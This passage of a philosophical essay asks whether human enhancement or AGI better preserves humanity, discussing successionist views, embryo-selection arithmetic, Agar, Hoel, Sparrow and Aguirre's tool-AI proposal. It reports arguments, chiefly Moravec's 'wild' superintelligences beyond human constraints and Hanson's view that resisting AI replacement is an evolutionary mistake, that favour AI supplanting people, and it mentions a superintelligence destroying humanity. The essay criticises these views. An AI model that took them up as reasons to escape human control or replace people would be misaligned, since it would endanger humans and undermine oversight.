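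Preserving humanity also doesn't seem to require the survival of our species. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage causes all our successors to develop heritable traits, and that biologists rightly classify them as a new species. These successors can still appreciate most of our culture, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Sauchelli suspects that at least some researchers who study extinction risks would deny that we had gone extinct. Those researchers would be right, because reclassifying these people would take away nothing that anyone had wanted to preserve.

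### A definition that includes human bodies

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". On this definition, humanity ends in all three of her futures, because each lacks at least one of these. It also ends if AI systems replace people or if everyone uploads their mind to a computer, even if the machines could do everything people can.

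She accepts the strong consequence that a future with intelligent life but no humans would be no better than human extinction. This does not follow from the definition alone, because someone could agree that humanity would be gone and still think a planet of happy machines much better than a lifeless one.

Defining humanity to include human bodies favours enhancement over AGI, but the definition does not cover every possible enhanced person. Finneron-Burns uses "humans" to mean members of *Homo sapiens*. If genetic editing eventually produced a new species, its members would not have human bodies in her sense, and humanity would have ended. Yet she says in a footnote that people would likely not be concerned if *Homo sapiens* evolved into another species of *Homo*, and she takes this as a sign that the species itself is not what they want to preserve. She could remove this tension by counting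 bodies that descend from human ones as human.

Frick's separate generations are another difficulty. They satisfy the definition because they have human bodies, can reason, make a culture of their own, and may flourish. Finneron-Burns herself suggests that his story leaves out people's connection to past and future generations, but the definition does not mention this connection. The definition would need to require an inherited culture.

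Sauchelli questions why biological bodies should matter in deciding who counts as humanity's descendants. He replies that the feeling of kinship Finneron-Burns appeals to would need a sufficiently strong motivation behind it before it could guide policy. A shared life supports loyalty to one's family, but it is less obvious what supports loyalty based on having a biological body.

### What we are and who comes after us

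Sauchelli approaches the question by asking what kind of thing a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a biological organism, while on the psychological approach each of us is a mind or self, which need not last exactly as long as the organism. If a surgeon moved a woman's brain into another body and her memories and character went with it, many people would say that she now had a new body, which suggests that they identify her with her mind.

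Animalism implies that no non-biological AI could be one of us. On the psychological approach, the answer depends on what minds require. If consciousness needs living tissue, only an AI with the right biological parts could qualify. If functionalism is true and the right processing is enough, some AI systems might already count as one of us, or might later. Sauchelli doubts that present systems qualify, because he is not convinced that digital machines can have the kind of consciousness that people have. He adds that machines might deserve moral consideration anyway, as some animals do.

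One of his examples counts heavily against a purely biological test. Suppose the environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. They may later choose to return to biological bodies like ours. Animalists would have to say that the original people went extinct, even if the procedure worked perfectly. That is hard to believe, because these people would remember their childhoods and go home to the same families.

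A theory of what a person is does not tell us who that person's descendants are. A daughter is her mother's descendant even though she does not have her mother's memories. If shared capacities were enough to make someone a descendant, humanity could survive through intelligent aliens who had minds exactly like ours but no connection to us.

Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" avoids this result but is still too broad. It would include octopuses that evolved the ability to reason ten million years after the last person died, even though nothing about them came from us. Ord's version is better because it includes new kinds of moral agents only if we somehow give rise to them. It leaves open whether building something counts as giving rise to it in the relevant sense, as having a child does.

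### Mind children

Those who call AIs our offspring argue that descent can pass through culture as well as genes. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observes that humans evolved from organisms defined almost entirely by their genes, but now also depend on a vast body of cultural information stored in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, he writes, but machines do more of this work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without human biology.

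Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, expected intelligent machines to grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called them "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people, like parents, should give the machines every advantage and bow out when they themselves could no longer contribute. People might first enjoy a comfortable retirement, looked after by "tame" superintelligences. But he thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones, which would be beyond human constraints.

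If these machines shared people's goals and values, it would be reasonable to call them children of our minds, but it is harder to see why the wild ones would keep sharing them. Much of Moravec's plan in 2000 also relied on resemblance rather than inheritance. He wanted engineers to build robot intelligence in small steps that roughly retraced the evolution of animals. He judged that the robots of 2000 had about the brainpower of a guppy, and expected later ones to match a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. By his estimate, computers were gaining capacity about ten million times as fast as the largest nervous systems had. But two things can become alike without either inheriting anything from the other, as bats and birds did when they evolved wings separately.

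His later robots come closer to inheriting something. They would learn from simulations of people's goals, beliefs and feelings, and a robot could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner liked candlelit dinners. Understanding a person's wishes in this way is part of what children learn from their parents, but a good butler can do it without being a descendant.

The phrase "mind children" now covers quite different hopes. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that they were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He said people could upload their consciousness instead. But an upload of the host would be the host himself or a copy of him, so it would not start a life of its own as a child does.

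### Descendants in Darwin's sense

The economist Robin Hanson, who did AI research for nine years, argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AIs are literally our descendants. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their behaviour and that of their descendants. In this sense, he says, most human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He argues that AIs will carry these "genes" too, because developers are giving them tendencies to express and value such things as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs that help to build better AIs will pass these tendencies on.

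He concludes that an instinct to fight human-level AIs is an evolutionary mistake. Natural selection favours creatures that are wary of rivals living alongside them but indulgent towards their own descendants, even strange ones, and he considers these AIs future descendants rather than present rivals. He compares people who want to stop AI to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth in case settlers in space one day outnumber those who stayed behind.

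In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson defends his use of the word. He says that, under the general theory of selection, anything has descendants if it tends to cause similar things with a similar tendency. If a kicked pebble knocks other pebbles the same way, those are technically its descendants, though of little value because they inherit so few features and soon stop. A computer virus that can change its own copies is a better candidate, as is a novel that leads other authors to write similar ones.

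This definition is consistent, but very little is needed to qualify as a descendant. People who want humanity to survive would not be satisfied if only its novels did. Hanson can agree, because he thinks some descendants are more worth indulging than others. He favours those that inherit more features, need more support, do less harm to other descendants and are more likely to spread widely. Advanced AIs seem to him to meet these criteria unusually well, because they are inheriting nearly all of our culture that they can.

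Some of Hanson's readers answered that people care about particular human beings and about humanity's shared traits, but rarely about descendants as such. One wrote that defining "descendants" to include AIs doesn't show that people who want human grandchildren should want AI descendants too. Another thought that machines with brains and bodies so different from ours might as well be invaders.

The objection that Hanson stretches the word "descendants" is a good one. A couple who longed for grandchildren would not be satisfied to learn that their recipes had become popular, even though Hanson's definition counts both as descendants. His appeal to natural selection does not answer the objection, because what selection favours is not a guide to what people ought to want. Selection favours men who father as many children as possible, but few people think this gives men a reason to do so.

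AIs would also be rivals of descendants who already exist. A girl born this year would be an adult in the 2040s and could compete with the AIs of that decade for work, land and influence. Hanson's comparison with space works because the settlers would have left Earth to those who stayed. If AIs crowded out human children, they would do badly by one of his own standards, doing little harm to other descendants. They would do better in the peaceful-replacement case, where nobody is crowded out.

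### Robots as a last resort

The philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) value humanity highly but would accept artificial heirs. In *Human Extinction and AI*, they argue that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" because they are sentient, conscious and rational. Borrowing from Guy Kahane, they also argue that if nothing beyond Earth has value for its own sake, life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe. Humans and what they do would account for the largest part of it, and their extinction would be a loss on a cosmic scale.

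Lavazza and Vilaça want people to prevent extinction if they can. If something like a runaway climate or an incurable virus makes it unavoidable, they want humanity to pass on as much of its value as possible to humanoid robots. Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother whose daughter is gravely ill plans for a robot to learn the girl's manner and take her place if she dies. In Lavazza and Vilaça's version, a robot would learn a person's memories from stories, pictures and sounds, and the person's character from their history. Other robots would not resemble anyone in particular. A machine-learning system would help decide which people to copy and which traits all the robots should share, such as an aversion to harming others.

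These robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still save part of humanity's value, because they could act morally, advance knowledge and perhaps even restart sentient life from chemicals. They say the robots' value comes from their continuity with human beings, which does not fit easily with intrinsic value in the strict sense. If human value lies in consciousness and reason, a conscious robot has it with or without that continuity. A robot that isn't conscious would lack most of that value even if it faithfully imitated a dead girl.

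They even suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might be a kind of successor, since humans would have created and educated it. They compare it with Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have descendants, some good and some bad. But Cain was a member of the family before the murder, and being made and taught by humans would not give a machine the same standing. If it killed everyone, that would be good evidence that it had never regarded humans as its people.

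In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary, Alexandre Erler argues that such a machine, in the usual scenarios, would be an unconscious tool that pursued a goal in a perverse way, for instance by giving everyone cancer to find a cure quickly. There is little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir. Erler also worries that they accept extinction too readily, and that the effort of preparing successors might be better spent on preventing it. He concedes that having no plan for the worst case could be irresponsible.

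Most of his commentary concerns psychological continuity without consciousness. Philosophers usually define psychological continuity as a strong enough chain of connections between a person's mental states over time, including beliefs, desires and memories. It does not require unbroken experience, which nobody has, since people sleep. If we can define mental states by what they do, without mentioning how they feel, an unconscious machine could have the right chain of connections to a living person. If such continuity is what makes someone the same person, that person would survive as the machine. Surviving this way might even be good for them, if things like knowledge and achievement are good without anybody experiencing them.

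Erler thinks this is coherent but relies on disputed assumptions that do not fully persuade him. He expects that few people would choose extra years of life as a sort of sleepwalker, even if they could acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or finish a novel that neither they nor anyone else would ever consciously read. The same doubt applies to successors who do not continue any particular person's life, so he thinks the proposal would be far stronger if it called for conscious machines. If people survived as such machines, humanity would disappear but the individuals would not, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction.

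Erler's example shows that a being can carry on someone's memories and projects and still have little value as an heir. It also suggests that when continuity matters to people, it is because the heir understands what those projects meant to them, as a daughter does when she finishes her father's book. A machine that felt nothing would complete the text without that understanding.

### Five cases

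The table applies the four tests to five possible successors.

| Successor | Biological descent | Shared capacities | Memory and culture | Upbringing and recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child chosen by embryo selection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People after ten edited generations | Yes, even if they form a new species | Probably, depending on the edits | Yes, if each generation teaches the next | Yes from one generation to the next, but perhaps not from first to last |
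| Uploaded human mind | Only if it is still the person who was born | Yes, if conscious | Yes | It remembers its upbringing, but others may not accept it |
| AI trained on human writing | No | Unsettled | In part | Not through training alone |
| AI with no human data | No | Possibly | No | No, unless people later bring it into their lives |

A child born through embryo selection is the easiest case, because selection does not change any genes. She is her parents' descendant on any reasonable test, and anyone who denied this would have to exclude many other children too.

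Ten generations of editing would take about 250 to 300 years. The people born at the end would descend from today's humans, whatever biologists called them. If parents kept raising children and telling them about their grandparents, there would be continuity of memory and upbringing as well. Recognition could still fade, because each generation might find its own children entirely familiar while the people who made the first edits would struggle to relate to the tenth generation. That happens without editing too, since a farm labourer from 1726 would find much of modern life bewildering. But editing could also remove capacities such as humour or grief, and at some point anyone who defines descendants by shared capacities would have to say that the line had ended. Moderately edited people would therefore count as humanity's descendants on most of these tests, but whether extremely edited people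 would count depends on the test.

Whether the upload counts depends almost entirely on the test used. An animalist will say that the person died and the computer holds an imitation, while a functionalist who takes the psychological approach will say that she survived and now exists on a computer. If the upload is conscious, she has the strongest continuity of memory of the five, because she remembers a human childhood first-hand.

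An AI that learned without human data would not be our descendant, and its case is nearly as clear as the child's. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. A general intelligence that learned similarly would have human makers but would know nothing of their history. It might be able to reason and feel, but those abilities would not make it our descendant, just as they would not make an alien one.

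A conscious machine could, however, join a human lineage later. Roman aristocrats without sons adopted heirs to carry on their families, and nobody thought the families had died out. If people welcomed a machine into their lives, taught it their history and came to love it, and it thought of them as its family, it would be pedantic to call it a stranger. The Romans adopted other humans, though, and the family had to be there to adopt them. A machine civilisation that found humanity's archives after everyone had died could admire its predecessors, but nobody would be left to adopt it.

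AI trained on human writing is the most important case for the choice between enhancement and AGI, and the least settled. Such an AI inherits far more writing than any child could read. But people also pass on a great deal that they never write down, such as how to calm a baby or tell when a friend is hurt. The AI also inherits most from people who wrote a lot, and very little from those whose songs and stories existed only in speech.

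Training is not much like upbringing either. Developers adjust a network's internal numbers until it predicts text well, then adjust them further until it gives the answers they prefer. Parents correct their children too, but they also live with them, depend on them in old age and have to answer to them when they grow up. A language model may write "we" to refer to human beings, but it would have learned to do that from the text whether or not it recognised anyone as family, so the word is no evidence that it does. Developers could bring up future systems over years of shared life, and those systems might then count as descendants.

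On present evidence, such an AI partly passes one test, and for each of the others it either fails or the answer is unclear. Someone who thinks only culture matters can call it a descendant, but anyone who also requires experience or a relationship of mutual recognition has good reason not to yet.

Someone can consider AGI a descendant of humanity and still not want it to replace humanity. Italian and French both descend from Latin, but if French died out, people would still see that as a loss, even though Italian survived. A couple who adopt a son have no less reason to want their daughter to live. If AIs are humanity's children, they are one branch of the family, and people who want its lineages to survive have a reason to preserve the human branch too.

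## Whether enhancement preserves humanity better than AGI does

The preservation argument works only if enhancement would keep more of humanity than AGI would. This seems obviously true of mild enhancement, because a child whose parents selected her as an embryo is as human as any other child. But people who propose enhancement as an answer to AGI usually want much stronger enhancement, and preserving humanity is rarely their reason.

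### Why advocates want enhancement

tsvibt asks whether raising human intelligence would increase or reduce the risk from AGI. He starts from the belief that empowering people is good, because they can then get more of what they value. One result would be abundance, which would weaken the motive for building AGI. Nobody needs to gamble on a machine to cure cancer if millions of geniuses are already working on it.

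He also thinks that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and how to care for the patient afterwards. A safe AGI is likewise harder to build than a lethal one, and people may get only one try, so he expects extra brainpower to help safety work more than reckless development. Some of the enhanced people would work on AGI themselves, but he thinks they would see the danger more easily, and that other researchers would find it harder to ignore warnings from people obviously cleverer than themselves.

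tsvibt partly defers to Yudkowsky, who, he says, sees intelligence amplification as a main way to avoid extinction once people have managed to delay AGI for a time. Yudkowsky's hope is that much smarter people could work out how to make AGI do what humans want.

These arguments are about safety and empowerment, not humanity's final value, and a kind AGI might empower people too.

*An evaluative conservative case for biomedical enhancement* (2016), by the philosopher John Danaher, comes closer to the preservation reason. Danaher starts from Cohen's conservatism and argues that people may need biomedical enhancement to protect the values in their political, economic and personal lives from technologies outside the body. People who value earning their own living, for example, might have to become more capable to keep doing so among machines. But three years later, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*,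 Danaher doubted that this would work, because enhancement technologies were still basic and not improving quickly.

### Going slowly

The case that enhancement preserves humanity is strongest if it proceeds in small steps. Parents would raise children who differed slightly from them and who knew their grandparents. Each generation could decide whether to go further, and could stop if a change went badly.

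In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) proposes a version of this in which each step is at most a moderate improvement for the person who receives it. Before taking the next step, society should pause for a long time and debate it democratically. If the only step available is radical, people should not take it. After many generations, people might be far more capable than anyone alive today without anyone having made a sudden leap.

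Each generation's consent is weaker than it sounds. Brennan measures a person's starting point at age two or later and allows large changes before then, because a small child has little identity to lose. The people most affected by these changes would therefore have no say in them. Their parents would decide, as they already do about schools and vaccinations.

Enhancement might also be hard to stop. Even couples who voted for a pause might fly abroad for treatment if they saw other people's children getting ahead. Still, the decision would remain with human beings, and anyone could go back to having children in the ordinary way. People born after a handover to AGI could reverse it only if the AGI let them.

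Each small step of enhancement connects parents to their own children. The change to AGI could also be gradual, taking two or three centuries in the peaceful-replacement case, but it would hand over one activity after another to beings who had no human parents. Going slowly would make that change less frightening, but it would not supply the connection between parents and children.

### Five points a generation

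Embryo selection shows how slow a gradual path might be. Suppose a couple have ten embryos and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. On average, the best of ten random draws is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with IQ, the expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

$$1.54\times 0.3\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 4.9\text{ points}$$

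The division by $\sqrt{2}$ reflects the fact that genetic scores vary less among embryos from the same parents than among strangers.

The calculation assumes that the parents care only about intelligence and that all ten embryos are healthy enough to become children, though for many couples some would not be. It also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as differences between strangers. It may do worse with siblings, because some of its apparent accuracy can come from the homes that children grow up in. The gain is also only an average, and siblings typically differ by about 12 points anyway, so a single family would be unlikely to notice it.

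Published estimates are both lower and higher than this figure. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues calculated that selection with the scores then available would add about 2.5 points. The formula gives the same result for five embryos and a correlation of 0.2. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten, but they assumed a far more accurate score, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7.

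tsvibt wants people seven standard deviations above average, which is 105 points. At 4.9 points a generation, that would take more than 21 generations, or nearly six centuries if each generation lasts 27 years. Even this is optimistic, because it supposes that every couple takes part and that later rounds of selection work as well as the first.

AI improves on a shorter timescale than human enhancement. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires an 80 per cent success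 rate. At these rates, the length would double two or three times during a pregnancy. Nobody can convert task lengths into IQ points, and the trend may not last. But a child whose parents chose her as an embryo in 2026 will not be an adult until the mid-2040s.

Enhancement therefore cannot outpace AGI. People can choose between them only if they delay AGI for decades, and Yudkowsky's hope already assumes a delay.

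### What the other methods can do

Germline editing might go faster, but it has hardly begun. As *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* recounts, the first babies with edited DNA were born in China in 2018, in an experiment by the scientist He Jiankui that was widely condemned for its risks, poor consent and lack of oversight. He tried to make the children resistant to HIV by changing one gene. Intelligence depends on the environment and a great many genes, and scientists understand few of those genes' effects. They would also have to wait years to find out whether an edit had worked. In 2025 the American company Preventive raised $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely, and it says it aims to prevent disease.

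Brain interfaces have so far been treatments. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first implant into a person in January 2024. The man, who had been paralysed by an injury, used it to move a computer cursor by thinking. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent.

Shulman and Bostrom considered a quicker kind of embryo selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos, choose the best again and repeat. They thought ten rounds might raise IQ by up to 130 points. Nobody has done this with human embryos. Ten generations would pass in a laboratory, and no one would grow up between rounds and have the chance to decide against another. The method would be faster than gradual enhancement but would lose its continuity, because the parents would have a child who differed enormously from them.

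### Agar's objection to radical enhancement

Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement but thinks radical enhancement would end humanity. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) quotes his definitions, in which moderate enhancement improves people's abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for human beings, and radical enhancement takes them far beyond. Agar's benchmarks are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122.

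The people tsvibt wants are hard to place on this scale. About a hundred billion humans have lived, so an ability that occurs once in a trillion births has probably never occurred. One such person might be only a little more able than the most able person in history, a difference Agar could call moderate, but a society of them would be unlike anything that has existed.

*The Species-Relativist Argument* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2011) reconstructs Agar's argument against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End*. In this reconstruction, members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. Radical enhancement would probably create a new species, whose way of life might have no value for us. Since people should act on their own values, they should not create it. Bronstein's *Book review* (2010) supports this with the example of chimpanzees, our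 close relatives, which enjoy picking lice out of one another's hair, a pleasure few people share. Bostrom has suggested that posthumans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics, but Bronstein agrees with Agar that nobody has good grounds for expecting this.

Agar's argument depends heavily on the boundary between species. He defines a species by whether its members are able and willing to reproduce with one another, but it is not obvious why this should decide which lives have value for us. Bronstein suggests thinking of a species as a group engaged in a common act of social reproduction. Edited children would then remain human as long as their parents raised them and passed on a way of life. This definition fits better with what people want to preserve, and it makes the pace of change matter more than the total amount.

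Agar also fears for people who remain unenhanced. Radically enhanced people might treat them as humans now treat animals, and people who expected to live for a thousand years would have a strong motive to test medicines on those who would die soon anyway. Enhancement could therefore endanger ordinary humans in much the same way as AGI. Brennan admits that some communities would probably refuse every improvement, as the Amish avoid much modern technology. Even a slow programme of enhancement might therefore leave a minority dependent on the goodwill of enhanced people.

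Agar says that because radical enhancement could have a terrible outcome, its supporters must show that they can avoid it. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that a precautionary rule like this is incomplete until someone specifies how bad an outcome must be, how much evidence is needed and what people should do about it. Any reasonable version of the rule would count at least as strongly against AGI, because nobody has ever lived alongside an AGI. Agar may be right that radical enhancement would not preserve humanity, but this does not show that AGI would preserve it any better.

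### Hoel's Shakespeare test

Hoel wants humans to remain human and opposes both AGI and most genetic enhancement. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, he proposes testing any future civilisation by asking whether its members could still appreciate Shakespeare and whether anything in the plays would still be true of them. A civilisation that had no use for stories about parents, lovers and enemies would fail this test.

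Hoel's test allows some changes that Agar would reject. Hoel thinks that people who had eliminated disease or death could still recognize themselves in Shakespeare, and points out that many of the characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. Agar counts a life much longer than Calment's as radical enhancement. Hoel's test seems better suited to the preservation argument because it is based on what people value in human life, not on how much an ability has increased. But some machines might also pass it. Hoel objects to AI because it may well be unconscious and so appreciate nothing, and that objection would not apply to the conscious machines in the peaceful-replacement case.

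He expects genetic enhancement to fail because parents would choose traits that benefit their own child. He explains this with a rule from evolutionary biology. A gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

$$rb>c$$

where $r$ is how closely related the helper is to those it helps, $b$ is the benefit to them and $c$ is the cost to the helper. Some biologists add a further benefit, $B_e$, because groups of altruists do better than groups of selfish individuals:

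$$rb+B_e>c$$

Hoel thinks parents would ignore $B_e$. He thinks they would choose intelligence over empathy and athletic ability over bravery, and would raise gifted people who despised everyone else.

This worry is overstated for embryo selection. A child whose parents chose her embryo for its high intelligence score should be about as kind as a child from one of their other embryos would have been, unless the same genes also make people less kind. Parents also have selfish reasons to want an affectionate child. The worry is more serious for editing, which would let parents trade one trait against another more freely.

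Hoel makes a stronger case against linking brains together. Surgeons used to treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain, and in experiments some patients who had this surgery behaved as if they had two streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that connecting two people's brains closely enough would merge their streams into one. A civilisation that merged everybody in this way could be made entirely of human tissue and contain no individual people. It would descend from humanity more directly than any AI, but would have lost almost everything people mean by human life.

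### Yesterday's child

In *Yesterday's child*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019) points out that rapid progress in gene editing would soon make each generation's enhancements out of date. Children conceived in 2035 would have better genes than those conceived in 2030, but worse genes than those conceived in 2040. A person can learn new skills, but she could not replace the genes her parents gave her as an embryo.

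Sparrow expects employers to prefer the newest cohort and parents to regret not waiting. People might come to rank one another by the year of their enhancement. He also thinks people would begin to resemble products, because newer versions would make them obsolete. His earlier paper, *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015), described competition between these cohorts as an "enhanced rat race".

Sparrow's argument depends on rapid progress, which he accepts only for the sake of discussion. If progress is slow, people might experience the differences between cohorts much as they now experience ageing or changes in technology. But then enhancement would also do little about AGI for a very long time.

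Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, answers that a person cannot become obsolete, even if their genes do. He says he would be furious if a ban on enhancement had denied him an extra 80 years of life because children born later might get another 240. People who carry the gene for Huntington's disease live shorter lives than most, but nobody considers them obsolete. He thinks societies could choose to treat everyone as equals and share enhancements fairly.

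That is a good answer on behalf of the children, but Sparrow's point also raises a difficulty for anyone who supports enhancement as a way to preserve humanity. Cohen objected to treating valuable things as mere placeholders for something better. If parents came to see every cohort as an improved version of the last, they would find it harder to say why the next version should not be a machine. They could avoid this by treating enhancement as something they do for a particular child, like paying for her music lessons.

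Danaher thinks that robots and AI are much more likely than gene editing to make people obsolete soon, and that people could respond by no longer valuing one another mainly for what they produce. Enhancement could then aim to make people more playful or more attentive to the present.

### How values might drift

Enhancement can change what people care about as well as what they can do. Milder treatments already change what people care about occasionally. Brennan describes research on deep brain stimulation, in which doctors implant electrodes to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients see their symptoms improve but also acquire new dispositions and wonder whether a feeling comes from them or from the device.

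Agar fears that radically enhanced people would find their earlier lives boring and let the memories fade. They might be happy about this, because they would judge the change by the standards it had given them. Blackford thinks that people facing such a choice can rely only on their current values, which include some openness to change. Students leaving for university, for example, expect their opinions to change and accept this. Blackford doubts that this openness extends to anything as dramatic as radical enhancement, and sees some reason to proceed gradually.

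Small changes can still add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation kept 95 per cent of its parents' values. About 60 per cent of the original values would remain after ten generations and about 36 per cent after twenty, even though parents in every generation had no trouble understanding their children.

People in every century have feared death, wanted their neighbours' respect and loved their babies, and these drives limit how strange a culture can become as it changes. Genetic editing could alter them. Someone who wanted to enhance people and preserve humanity would therefore have reason to be much more careful with genes that affect temperament than with genes that protect against disease. Genes that affect intelligence call for an intermediate level of care, because more intelligent people may reason their way to new values even if their emotions have not been edited.

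Brennan accepts that a successful enhancement programme could cut people off from their ancestors. To illustrate, Brennan imagines that our species had evolved from *Homo erectus* only 300 to 500 years ago. We would be more curious about *Homo erectus* than we are now, but we still would not value a living one as highly as a person. Brennan describes the loss as part of humanity's growth. A successionist could say the same about replacement by AGI, but with enhancement, those who grew would at least be the children and grandchildren of the people who chose it.

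### Repairing people or starting again

Shiller expects new minds to be easier to perfect than human ones, partly because nobody designed the human body to be easy to fix. Genes interact with one another and with their surroundings in complicated ways, so removing one flaw may cause a worse one elsewhere. He wrote in 2017 that AI was advancing much faster than efforts to cure people's emotional troubles, and developments since then support his claim. He adds that even if both projects finished at the same time, humans would still need a lot of food, land and property.

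AI has become more capable, but that doesn't mean it has a better life. Nobody knows whether today's systems have lives that can go well at all, so progress in AI is not yet progress towards the happy beings Shiller has in mind. Developers of a new kind of mind would also have little experience to guide them, while doctors have thousands of years of evidence about what makes human beings suffer and what helps them. Anyone who enhances people can also start from a kind of life that is often good already.

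The point about resources is uncertain for similar reasons. A human body uses about 100 watts, though a modern way of life uses far more. Whether a conscious machine with an equally rich life could use less power depends on what consciousness requires.

Shiller may still be right that starting again would be easier. This would matter a great deal to someone who only wanted the world to contain the best possible lives, but it is not an argument against wanting to preserve humanity.

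### Powerful tools without AGI

People could also become more capable without changing their bodies or building AGI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes developing AI as a tool. He defines AGI by the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and thinks this combination would let machines replace people wholesale. A system with only one or two of these properties, such as a program that designed drugs brilliantly but did nothing else, could be extremely useful and remain under human control.

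He wants governments to track the computing power that AI systems use and set hard limits on it, to keep companies from building the full combination. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits through them. Developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent would be strictly liable for any harm, while makers of safer tools would have some protection from liability.

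Aguirre does not propose this alongside enhancement. He lists the bioengineering of humans among the technologies that societies have already chosen to limit.

If the aim is to preserve humanity, his course has a clear advantage over radical enhancement. People would have children in the usual way, and nobody would have to ask whether those children were still human. Tools could also provide much of the abundance that tsvibt hopes to get from geniuses, and do so sooner. So enhancement may preserve humanity better than AGI does and still not be the best way to preserve it.

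Keeping AI a tool may be difficult. The systems METR tests already carry out long tasks on their own, so governments would have to restrain a kind of product that companies are selling now. Aguirre wants people to combine limited tools under human oversight, but a careless company could combine them into something that acted much like AGI.

People might also lose their leading role while remaining nominally in charge. If a minister approved all of an AI system's recommendations because she could not follow its reasoning, the system would be a tool only in name. Aguirre proposes building systems no more capable than people can control, which would sometimes mean choosing a less capable tool that its users understood.

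Moderate enhancement could help because somewhat more able people could supervise somewhat more powerful tools, and they would not need to be seven standard deviations above average to do it. At five points a generation, however, enhancement would contribute little for many decades, whereas education could start at once.

Aguirre allows that humanity might one day choose to build more independent systems, which he hopes would be wise benefactors. He thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision, once it knows how to build them safely. If people kept AI as a tool in the meantime, their descendants could still choose enhancement, AGI or neither. But radical enhancement could change the people who make that choice, and AGI could take it away from them.

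## How much the reason weighs against its costs

Someone who believes that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake still has to decide how much to give up to preserve it. Frick admits that he has no account of how strong the reason to preserve humanity is, so we cannot tell from his argument whether it outweighs the good that AGI might do. But we can work out how strong the reason would need to be.

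### A rule for the choice

Suppose people can either enhance themselves first and leave AGI until later, or build AGI soon. Let $p_E$ be the chance that humanity continues if enhancement comes first, and $p_A$ the chance if AGI comes soon. Let $V$ be the value of humanity's continuing and $B$ the benefits that people forgo by delaying AGI. They should enhance first if

$$(p_E-p_A)\,V > B$$

If humanity is 95 per cent likely to continue with enhancement first and 80 per cent likely with AGI soon, the difference is 0.15, and the condition becomes

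$$V>\frac{B}{0.15}\approx 6.7B$$

On these made-up figures, someone should wait if they think humanity's continuation is worth ten times the forgone benefits, but not if they think it is worth five times those benefits.

$V$ includes only humanity's final value. If AGI might kill people, those deaths count against having it soon, so they reduce $B$. Including them in $V$ would mix the fear of danger with the wish to preserve humanity.

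If humanity is as likely to continue with AGI as with enhancement, the left side is zero and cannot exceed a positive $B$, whatever the value of $V$. Even a woman who would give her life for humanity has no reason of this kind to oppose an AGI that leaves humanity's prospects unchanged. In the peaceful-replacement case, humanity is certain to end with AGI. If enhancement would give it a 95 per cent chance of continuing, $V$ needs to be only about 1.05 times $B$.

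The difference could be negative. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects other new technologies to make the world more dangerous, and thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. If such dangers lowered $p_E$ to 75 per cent, the value of preserving humanity would be a reason to prefer building AGI.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay that argues for a very long pause, answers that nearly all the threats to humanity over the next thousand years come from humans, so a world that managed to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control the other threats too. This is only partly convincing, because governments could enforce a pause by watching a few chip makers and some enormous data centres, while a small laboratory might be enough to make a deadly virus.

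### A token population

In reply to people who value the human species, Shiller argues that if preserving a species has any value, it is unlikely to matter whether more than a token number of its members remain. People could keep a few small human communities and devote nearly everything else to artificial creatures. Humanity would then continue even if machines took over, so the reason to preserve it would not count against letting them do so.

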